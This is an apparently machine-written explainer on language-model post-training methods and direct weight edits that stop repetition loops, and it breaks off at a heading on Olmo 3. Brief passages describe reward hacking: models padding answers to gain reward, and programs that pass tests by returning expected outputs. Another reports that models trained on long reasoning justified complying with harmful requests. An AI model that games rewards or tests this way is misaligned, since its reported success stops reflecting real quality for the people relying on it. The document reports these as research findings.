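# Post-training of large language models and the use of component-level weight edits

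## What is post-training, and what is a component of a language model?

Post-training is the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and reason better. It usually changes a great many of the model's weights at once, which are the numbers that determine what the model computes. In a component-level edit, someone picks out only a few parts of the network and changes their weights directly, without a training run, using a formula or a diagnosis of what those parts do.

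Researchers have tried both post-training and component-level weight edits to fix repetition. Google's Gemma 4 chat models have been through post-training but can still get stuck when writing long factual lists. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the 31-billion-parameter version to list every episode of the television series *The Wire*, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched on. Five of eight attempts fell into a loop. Typically, the model repeats a short phrase until it reaches its token limit, without ever giving an answer. A smaller Gemma model, asked to list the 88 constellations, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for all the rest. Alibaba's Qwen team warns users that its 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model can get stuck in the same kind of thinking loop.

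The quickest remedy is a repetition penalty, which makes tokens the model has already used less probable without changing its weights. To change the model itself, a developer can train it further, for instance on pairs of continuations that start where a loop begins, with the one that avoids the loop marked as better. A developer can also find the parts of the network that make the loop more likely and edit them directly. Lazaridis and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen3.5-4B, using 20,000 preference pairs for the first and flipping the sign of 100 neurons for the second.

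### Predicting tokens and learning from the errors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. This suggests how a loop of repeated text can sustain itself, since each repeated phrase becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token and may make another copy more likely.

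During pre-training the model reads existing text and, at each position, assigns some probability p to the token that really comes next. The loss, L = −log p, is large when p is small. For each weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w measures how the loss would respond to a slight increase in that weight. A gradient step then moves every weight a little way downhill:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of pre-training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

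Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a document might. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same base model after post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training uses the same kind of gradient step as pretraining but a different objective, which may, for example, reward imitating example responses or assigning a higher probability to the better response in a pair.

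### One token's path through a layer

Qwen3.5-0.8B is small enough to describe with real numbers. It represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers and passes that vector through 24 layers. A layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward network"). Each block reads the vector and adds its output to it:

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

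(Both blocks read a rescaled copy of x, but this rarely matters here.) The running total x is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns x into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Because the blocks only add to x, we can ask what one part of a block contributed and in which direction. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) describes this model's residual stream as shifting in a consistent direction while the model is looping.

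Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head scores the earlier tokens for relevance and takes a weighted average of information from them. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of "bank", where a nearby "river" settles which kind of bank the text means. The head's result z is a short vector, 256 numbers long in this model's ordinary attention heads, and it cannot go into the residual stream as it stands. An output projection, a matrix of 1,024 rows and 256 columns, converts it. The heads in a layer each have their own slice of the layer's output matrix, so a developer can change what one head writes without touching its neighbours. Such a change also leaves alone where the head looks, since other matrices compute the relevance scores. (Only 6 of the 24 layers use ordinary attention. The other 18 use a cheaper variant called Gated DeltaNet, which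 also has heads.)

The MLP block works on each token separately. In this model it has 3,584 neurons per layer, and the most useful way to think about them comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, they write the block's output as

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Neuron i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both vectors with the same dimension as the residual stream. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the current input x matches the key. The neuron multiplies vᵢ by f(x · kᵢ) and adds the result to the stream. The function f sets negative values to zero, so the neuron adds nothing when the dot product is negative.

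Geva and colleagues tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They drew 160 keys at random, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns, which they found for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of next tokens and compared the top-ranked token with the one that followed the key's top passage. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the layers above, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance but still means that most values do not directly indicate a next word. These values can still add information that later layers use, but it is harder for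 a person to interpret. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the general picture. It compares these neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break activations into readable features, and finds only a small gap in interpretability.

Changing one neuron may not be enough to fix a behaviour, because a layer's output usually depends on many neurons together. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. Lazaridis and colleagues saw the same problem with the constellation list. When they zeroed the three neurons in one layer that pushed hardest towards the loop, failures fell from 13 to 4 in 128 attempts, but the remaining four still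 got stuck on a constellation name.

Newer models complicate the key a little. In Gemma 4 each neuron has two reading vectors, gᵢ and uᵢ, and its activation is

aᵢ = φ(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x)

where φ is a smooth relative of f. The second factor can be negative, in which case the neuron writes the reverse of its value. The value itself is one column of a matrix that model code usually labels down_proj. Zeroing that column silences the neuron, multiplying it by 3 amplifies it, and flipping its sign makes the neuron push the other way. In each case the neuron still fires on the same inputs as before.

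### What counts as a component-level edit

A component, then, is one attention head, one MLP neuron or one weight matrix. A component-level edit replaces the weights W of selected components with

W′ = W + ΔW

and leaves the rest of the model as it was. For an input h the component used to output Wh, and it now outputs Wh + ΔWh. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, work with exactly the two kinds of part described above, the output projection of a single head and the down_proj column of a single neuron, because both write straight into the residual stream.

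An edit differs from training in where the weights are changed and how the change is chosen. Both turn W into W + ΔW, and the algebra is similar. For one token, a gradient step changes a matrix by −η e hᵀ, where η is the learning rate, h is the input, and e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. This is a rank-one update, which means that it depends on one direction of the input and changes the output along one direction. Training adds up a very large number of these updates, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to express any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a function of its training examples.

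| Method | What changes | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text; the weights stay fixed | A person or program writes the prompt |
| Activation steering | The activations, while the model runs; the weights stay fixed | A direction measured in the model's activations, times a chosen strength |
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | Small added matrices B and A, giving W + BA | Gradient steps on B and A |
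| Localised fine-tuning | Selected components | Gradient steps |
| Model merging | As a rule, all the weights | Averages or sums over whole models |
| Component-level edit | Selected components | A formula or a reasoned diagnosis |

Steering is the method most similar to component-level weight editing. In its simplest form, it adds the same vector at every token, whereas the contribution of an edit, ΔWh, depends on the input and is zero when the edited neurons are inactive. Sun and colleagues object to steering partly for this reason and partly because intervening mid-computation is hard to combine with software built to serve models fast. An edited model performs the same operations as the original, with different weights. So does a LoRA model once its developer has added BA to W, after which it differs from an edited model only in how the weight change was produced.

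Localised fine-tuning targets a small part of the model, as an edit does, but still uses an optimizer to set the weights. One established form retrains only the last layer, which corrects a network's reliance on spurious features, according to *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026). How to classify task vectors, the weight differences between a fine-tuned model and its starting point, is a matter of convention. *Bench the Weights* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that debug networks, lists them under model editing, next to rank-one updates that rewrite single facts. They belong more naturally with merging, since training produced the weight differences and nobody selected components to change.

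Some methods are on the border between editing and training. Lazaridis and colleagues used gradients to rank neurons, then zeroed or flipped the chosen ones by hand. This is still an edit, because the gradients only helped them decide which neurons to change. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had the AI model GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B to stop its loops, and Astra found the strength of the edit by trial and error on practice problems. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a quantity under linear constraints. It picked the smallest change that pushed recorded looping activations away from the loop direction while barely moving productive ones. A linear program is an optimizer, but this one works on a table of recorded activations and never runs gradient descent on the language model's own loss. Sun and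 colleagues' formula is also the exact solution to an optimization problem, so it would be odd to count their method as an edit and exclude Barry's.

Barry's edit is also similar to steering. Its ΔW is u vᵀ, so at each token it adds the direction u, scaled by v · h, to the residual stream. If v · h were the same at every token, the edit would be equivalent to steering, and Barry found that an ordinary steering vector achieved the same result.

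An edit to the output layer can have some of the same effect as changing a sampling setting. Multiplying every token's score by a constant greater than 1 is equivalent to lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication of the work by Takehi and colleagues, Claude repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B through its output layer and raised its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. A control that changed only the overall scale accounted for about a third of that gain and nearly all of the gain in instruction following. The repair is a weight edit by definition, but a user could have gotten part of the benefit by lowering the temperature.

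### Target behaviour and utility

Any comparison between repairs needs two measurements. The first is of the target behaviour, which the developer set out to change, such as how often the model loops. The second is of utility, the model's performance on tasks that the repair should not affect. A count of loops means little by itself, because a model that stopped after one word would never loop.

The repetition penalty can make the two very different. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.30 broke one Gemma model's programming. In 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust programming task, the output ran to the maximum length with steadily worse syntax. Because the model had already used the correct command, writeln!, the penalty pushed it towards an invented one, writable!. Standard refusals came out as "I cannot help with thus".

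Preference training can also lower scores on unrelated tests, a loss researchers call the alignment tax, as Türkoğlu explains. When Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on their anti-loop pairs for a full pass through the data, six of seven capability scores dropped sharply, but an earlier checkpoint from the same procedure kept them. Changing the size of ΔW similarly adjusts the strength of an edit. Almost any method can improve the target attribute by giving up utility, so Sun and colleagues compare methods at matched downstream performance. They call this balance the attribute–utility trade-off.

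Both measurements can make a repair look better than it is. An edit to two neurons in the smallest Gemma model cut loops from 6 to 1 in 96 attempts, on prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edit. But on prompts with a fixed set of right answers, the model's lists contained only 69.5% of the required items, down from 79.5%. For utility, Lazaridis and colleagues report no statistically detectable loss on three further benchmarks, but they used only 500 questions for each. With the same two-neuron edit, the model scored 3.4 points lower on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, with a 95% interval from a loss of 8.4 points to a gain of 1.6. A test of that size could easily miss a loss that users would notice.

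## How do fine-tuning and preference methods change a model?

Post-training methods differ in who writes the training text and what feedback, if any, comes with it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person or a stronger model writes the responses and the model learns to imitate them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a score determines whether each one becomes more or less probable. Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) applied all three to Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The SFT stage used 2.15 million question–response pairs, the preference stage 260,000 pairs of responses, and the reinforcement learning stage 170,000 prompts.

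In the formulas below, q is a prompt, y is a response and yₜ is its t-th token. The probability that the model answers q with y is π(y | q), which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens. (Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, hence the π.)

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT applies the pre-training loss to example responses:

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is usually summed over only the response, with the prompt as context. A small number of examples can be enough if they are good. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples matched much larger models on alignment.

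The signal is easiest to see in the output layer, which has one row of weights wₐ for every token a in the vocabulary. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, write the SFT update for a one-token answer as

wₐ ← wₐ + η (1[a = a*] − π(a)) h

where a* is the example's token, h is the vector entering the layer, and 1[a = a*] equals 1 for the example's token and 0 for all others. Suppose the model gave the example's token a probability of 0.2 and some other token 0.5. The example's row moves by 0.8ηh and the other row by −0.5ηh. Had the example's token already been at 0.99, its row would have moved by only 0.01ηh. So most of the training signal comes from tokens that the model would probably not have written.

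Some of those tokens differ from the model's own choice only in style. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but training on an example that uses "four" makes "4" less probable. Liang and colleagues proved, in a simplified model, that fitting a teacher's style can by itself cause wrong answers on a task the model had already mastered. In their setup, every question has the answer yes or no, each answer has several wordings, and the model outputs the wording with the highest score. The teacher is always right, but it varies its wording for no and nearly always words yes the same way. Training raises the score of that one wording on prompts that resemble the new task, and the model can then output it even where the right answer is no. Because their model has a single trainable layer, the proof shows that style can be enough to cause forgetting, but not how much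 of the forgetting in real language models comes from style.

Models can also imitate style when they are fine-tuned on reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models of different strengths on the same long worked solutions to mathematics problems. The stronger models learned useful habits, such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end. The weaker ones improved little or got worse, including at mathematics, and mostly just wrote longer answers.

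### RLHF: a reward model and a penalty for drifting

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which a developer starts with an SFT model and samples two responses to each prompt. People then mark the one they prefer. The preferred response is labeled y_w (for "winner") and the rejected one y_l (for "loser").

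A separate network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give any response a score r(q, y). It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to people's choices:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp r(q, y_w) / [exp r(q, y_w) + exp r(q, y_l)] = σ(r(q, y_w) − r(q, y_l))

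where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If one response scores a point higher than another, the formula predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. For a two-point lead the figure is 88%. The reward model's loss on a pair is −log σ(r(q, y_w) − r(q, y_l)), so training widens the gap between the two scores. Only the gap matters. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave all the predictions as they were.

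The next step is to train the language model to score well, by maximising

average of r(q, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts and over responses that the model itself writes. Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log[π(y | q)/π_ref(y | q)] over the model's responses. It is zero while the two models are identical and grows as they move apart, and β sets how heavily that counts against the reward.

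The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want. It learned from responses the SFT model wrote, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that its scores become unreliable for responses very different from those. If annotators slightly favoured longer answers, for instance, the language model might earn more and more reward by padding its answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it should measure does not.

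No gradient can pass through the choice of a discrete token, so RLHF estimates one by trial and error. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and each token's probability then moves according to

change in weights ∝ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the token more probable. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the outcome was than expected, so the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

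Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI is widely thought to have used for the first ChatGPT, adds two things to this basic update. The first is a value model, another large network, which predicts the reward still to come at each token and so gives each token its own advantage. The second is a limit on how far one batch of responses can move the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO maximises

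min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage that had a probability of 0.10. Once its probability passes 0.12, the expression goes flat and the token stops contributing to the gradient until the next batch. A token that started at 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this can stop a model from learning rare but important reasoning steps.

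### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

PPO needs four large networks (the model in training, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value model) and must generate new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) to avoid most of this. They noticed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, which makes it possible to train directly on preference pairs. Lambert goes through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6*, and it is short enough to follow here.

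First, put the KL penalty inside the average. RLHF then maximises the average, over the model's own responses, of

r(q, y) − β log[π(y | q)/π_ref(y | q)]

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise. Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, which leaves the average of

log{ π(y | q) / [π_ref(y | q) exp(r(q, y)/β)] }

This would be a KL divergence if the quantity in square brackets were a probability distribution, but over all possible responses it adds up to some number Z(q) instead of 1. Dividing it by Z(q) fixes that, and costs nothing, because Z(q) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible model is therefore

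π*(y | q) = π_ref(y | q) exp(r(q, y)/β) / Z(q)

The ideal RLHF model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. The formula also shows why reward hacking is such a problem when β is small. At β = 0.1, if the reward model overrates a response by half a point, that response gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much weight as it should, relative to the others.

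Nobody can calculate Z(q), since it is a sum over every possible response. But solving the formula for the reward gives

r(q, y) = β log[π*(y | q)/π_ref(y | q)] + β log Z(q)

and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(q) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π*, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that people made, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

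L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | q)/π_ref(y_w | q)] − β log[π(y_l | q)/π_ref(y_l | q)] )

The reward model has dropped out. β times a response's log-ratio now does its job, and the data are simply the preference pairs.

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios for a pair of answers are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. If training then raises the log-ratio to 2 for the preferred answer, that answer becomes about 7.4 times as probable as before. If it lowers the log-ratio to −1 for the rejected answer, that answer becomes about 0.37 times as probable. With β = 0.1, the margin inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574, the loss falls to about 0.554.

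The gradient of the loss is

−β σ(−margin) [∇ log π(y_w | q) − ∇ log π(y_l | q)]

so a training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down, with a strength that depends on how well the model already separates them. In the example, σ(−margin) has gone from 0.5 to 0.43. It would be above 0.5 for a pair that the model ranked the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

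The loss depends on the margin alone, and this has an awkward consequence. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, although the preferred answer is now only 0.37 times as probable as it was at the start. Lambert shows this beginning to happen in a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin keeps widening while the preferred answers' own probability drifts down. The cause is that both answers depend on the same weights. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step along g_w − g_l changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

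‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

which is negative when the gradients overlap enough and g_l is the longer of the two. The lost probability has to go somewhere, and it can go to responses that are in neither half of the pair and that nobody has judged.

DPO's results also depend on the quality of its preference pairs. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five public DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, its ranking matched the marked preference in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model will be wrong in some of the mismatches, but the choice of data clearly mattered. With identical training settings, the best dataset raised a Llama model's average score over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0, while another raised it only to 50.4. A filtered mixture of all five scored higher than the best dataset and was 30% smaller.

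In the original tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment. Lambert today considers DPO a simple way to get a good model, but he thinks laboratories with enough engineers can usually reach higher performance with reinforcement learning, which keeps collecting new responses as the model changes.

### RLVR: rewards from checking the answer

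For some tasks a program can check the answer, so the developer doesn't need a model of human preferences. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, credit it with much of the recent improvement in reasoning. Each prompt comes with a check, such as a known numerical answer or a set of software tests. The model writes its own solutions and typically receives a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise.

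Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, is a popular algorithm for this. It keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. To estimate how well the model should expect to do on a prompt, it samples several answers and compares them with one another. Answer i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

with both statistics taken over the group. Suppose the model samples four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by n − 1 when it calculates the standard deviation gets 1.5 and −0.5.)

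GRPO then applies each answer's advantage to every one of its tokens. This is crude, because it makes all ten steps of a wrong answer less probable even if nine were good, and it makes faulty reasoning more probable when the answer happens to be right. Ideally, these errors average out over many samples.

If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal. This happens in 96% of groups when the model solves a problem 1% of the time. RLVR therefore works best on problems the model already solves sometimes.

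Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much weight each problem gets. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65, but if four succeed, each gets only 1. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, because dividing favours prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Lambert points out a drawback of omitting it, since a hard problem with only one correct attempt may be exactly the one worth learning from.

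A check is harder to fool than a reward model, and many developers who use RLVR turn off the KL penalty. But reward hacking is still possible, because a program can pass its tests by returning the expected outputs for the tested inputs while failing on all others.

### On-policy distillation

RLVR provides one number for a response that may run to thousands of tokens. On-policy distillation provides one for every token. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, reads it and calculates how probable each of the student's tokens would have been under its own predictions. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines the reward for a token as

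log π_teacher(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student gives its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61 and the token becomes less probable. If the two probabilities are swapped, the reward is +1.61. The update has the same form as in RLHF, with this reward in place of the advantage. The method needs only prompts and a teacher that, in the standard version, shares the student's vocabulary. A developer can also use several teachers, each for its own subject, and send each prompt to the right one, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes.

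These rewards add up to −KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) when averaged over the student's responses, so maximising them brings the student closer to the teacher. An exact calculation compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of computation. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the most common version uses only the token that the student sampled. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's 16 most probable tokens.

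The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to use either of two good phrasings and the student always uses the first. Then KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) is only log 2 ≈ 0.69, but KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student) is infinite, because the student gives zero probability to a phrasing the teacher uses half the time. *Muted Distillation* (2026) calls the student's objective mode-seeking because it penalizes the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but hardly at all for leaving out some of what the teacher would write. On-policy distillation can therefore produce a student that is reliable but less varied than its teacher. It also can't correct a mistake that the two models share, because the reward is zero when their probabilities are equal.

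### LoRA: a cheaper form for the weight change

A developer can combine any of these objectives with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA determines what shape the weight change can take, and leaves the loss as it was. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, training freezes W and learns two thin matrices instead, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns. The layer then uses

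W + BA = W + b₁a₁ᵀ + … + b_r a_rᵀ

where the b's are the columns of B and the a's are the rows of A. Each term is a rank-one update, so with r = 1 LoRA has exactly the same form as a rank-one edit.

In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the matrix that holds one layer's MLP values has 1,024 × 3,584 ≈ 3.7 million weights. With r = 8, B and A together have 8 × (1,024 + 3,584) = 36,864, about 1% as many, and the optimizer only has to keep running statistics for those. B normally starts at zero, so BA is zero too and the model begins training unchanged. If G is the gradient that ordinary training would have applied to W, then the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. Each is G with one dimension reduced to r by the other matrix.

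### Fixed data or the model's own outputs?

Researchers call training on other people's or other models' responses off-policy, and training on responses that the current model has just written on-policy.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model, beforehand | A correct token at every position |
| DPO | Usually other models or an earlier version of this one, beforehand | One comparison per pair |
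| RLHF with PPO | The model, during training | A reward-model score, which a value model spreads over the tokens |
| RLVR with GRPO | The model, during training | One checked result per response |
| On-policy distillation | The model, during training | A teacher's probability for every token |

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that fixed data can teach a model something it would almost never have written itself, whereas training on the model's own outputs corrects the mistakes it actually makes. An SFT example only teaches the model how to continue from a good beginning. In use, the model continues from its own tokens, so an early error can put it in a situation that no example covered, making further errors more likely.

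Jiang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same gradient as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π(y | q) when the model writes the example response y, and 0 when it writes anything else. A response with a probability of 1% has a reward of 100, and the reward grows as the probability falls, so SFT pushes the model hardest towards the responses it is least likely to write. One proposed correction weakens this effect by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability.

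This may help explain why reinforcement learning tends to do less damage to a model's other abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on new tasks, using the KL divergence on the new task to measure how far each trained model had moved from its starting point. That distance predicted how much the model forgot, whichever method was used. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually forgot less because they stayed closer to their starting point. On a toy image task with several equally correct labels, the researchers built SFT data that solved the task while moving the model as little as possible, and the model trained on this data forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

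The relationship looks weaker in other experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports R² = 0.96 for the original fit. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the relationship across several language models, methods and datasets and found a correlation of 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. It also confirmed that reinforcement learning forgets less, and that SFT forgets less when its examples come from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Distance from the starting model is therefore useful as a warning of forgetting, but it is a poor estimate of how much will occur.

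Liang and colleagues' simplified model suggests another reason. The reinforcement learning update for the output layer is

wₐ ← wₐ + η π(a) (R(a) − R̄) h

where R(a) is 1 for a correct answer and R̄ is the average reward. Suppose four wordings each have a probability of 0.25 and two of them are correct. Both correct ones move by 0.125ηh, so neither becomes the favourite. An SFT teacher with a favourite wording would have pulled them apart. The equality depends on averaging over every possible answer, though. In practice the model trains on a handful of samples, and chance will favour one wording or the other.

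A related claim, often repeated in 2025, is that reinforcement learning generalises to new kinds of task while SFT memorises. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the apparent difference depended a lot on how researchers ran the comparison. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*", Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and twelve other reasoning tasks. GRPO raised the average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well as GRPO at mathematics but worse on the other tasks, particularly when the solutions came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model.

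But GRPO had used eight attempts at each problem, and SFT only one. SFT nearly matched GRPO when the researchers gave it as many correct solutions as GRPO had produced, about 39,000. It matched GRPO when they added 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, to equal GRPO's total number of attempts. The wrong attempts may have helped because many of their steps were still right. SFT on the best mixture of data, 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, generalised better than GRPO.

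There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, some of the gap may have come from formatting. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would get about 10%. A score that low suggests that the grader often failed to find an answer. Second, most of the best training set came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues therefore show that SFT can pass on what GRPO found, but not that a developer could have skipped GRPO.

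Ren and colleagues found that some earlier comparisons stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long mathematical solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the base model at both, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Repetition mattered more than variety when the number of training steps was the same. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on the AIME24 mathematics competition, while one pass through the full dataset gave 48.0%.

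The habit of working through a problem seems to have transferred, more than any mathematics. Training on long solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the same model's AIME24 score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on real mathematics problems with solutions cut to a short summary and the answer raised it to only 17.0%. The same habit also made the trained models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They would write a justification such as "for educational purposes" in their reasoning and then comply. Safety declined much less in models trained on the short versions.

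Reinforcement learning also has side effects. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), earlier studies found that it can make tasks interfere with one another and narrow the range of solutions a model produces. The narrowing is a fairly natural result of training on a model's own outputs, since an approach that already works is sampled more often, and so rewarded more, than one the model rarely tries. Some researchers are now looking for methods between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the SFT loss unchanged and uses sampling to turn fixed examples into text closer to what the model would have written.

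## How do developers combine these methods into a pipeline?

Developers usually combine several of these methods by training a model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. The order matters because a method that helps at one stage can do harm at another. Up to 2025, most published pipelines were a single sequence of stages. Many pipelines from 2026 split into several models and then combine them.

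### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the classic pattern in March 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarises it as SFT on human demonstrations, then a reward model, then PPO. Meta repeated the reinforcement learning part over several rounds for Llama 2 in 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

Meta dropped PPO a year later, for Llama 3. In each of six rounds, it trained a reward model, sampled several responses to every prompt, kept those that scored best (a step called rejection sampling), fine-tuned on them and finished with DPO. It used the best models from each round in the next. Rejection sampling gets part of the benefit of reinforcement learning because the model still learns from text that a recent version of it wrote, and the setup is much simpler.

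Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2024, uses a simpler recipe of SFT, DPO and RLVR. The Tülu 3 paper coined the name RLVR.

DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning the main stage in January 2025. DeepSeek first ran GRPO on a base model without any SFT, and used the resulting model, R1-Zero, to seed reasoning behaviour for the full run. R1 itself went through a "cold-start" SFT stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a second SFT stage on filtered samples and a final round of reinforcement learning. The first SFT stage prepared the model for reinforcement learning, and the second consolidated what it had learned from it. DeepSeek then distilled R1 into smaller models.

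### What each stage of Olmo 3 contributed

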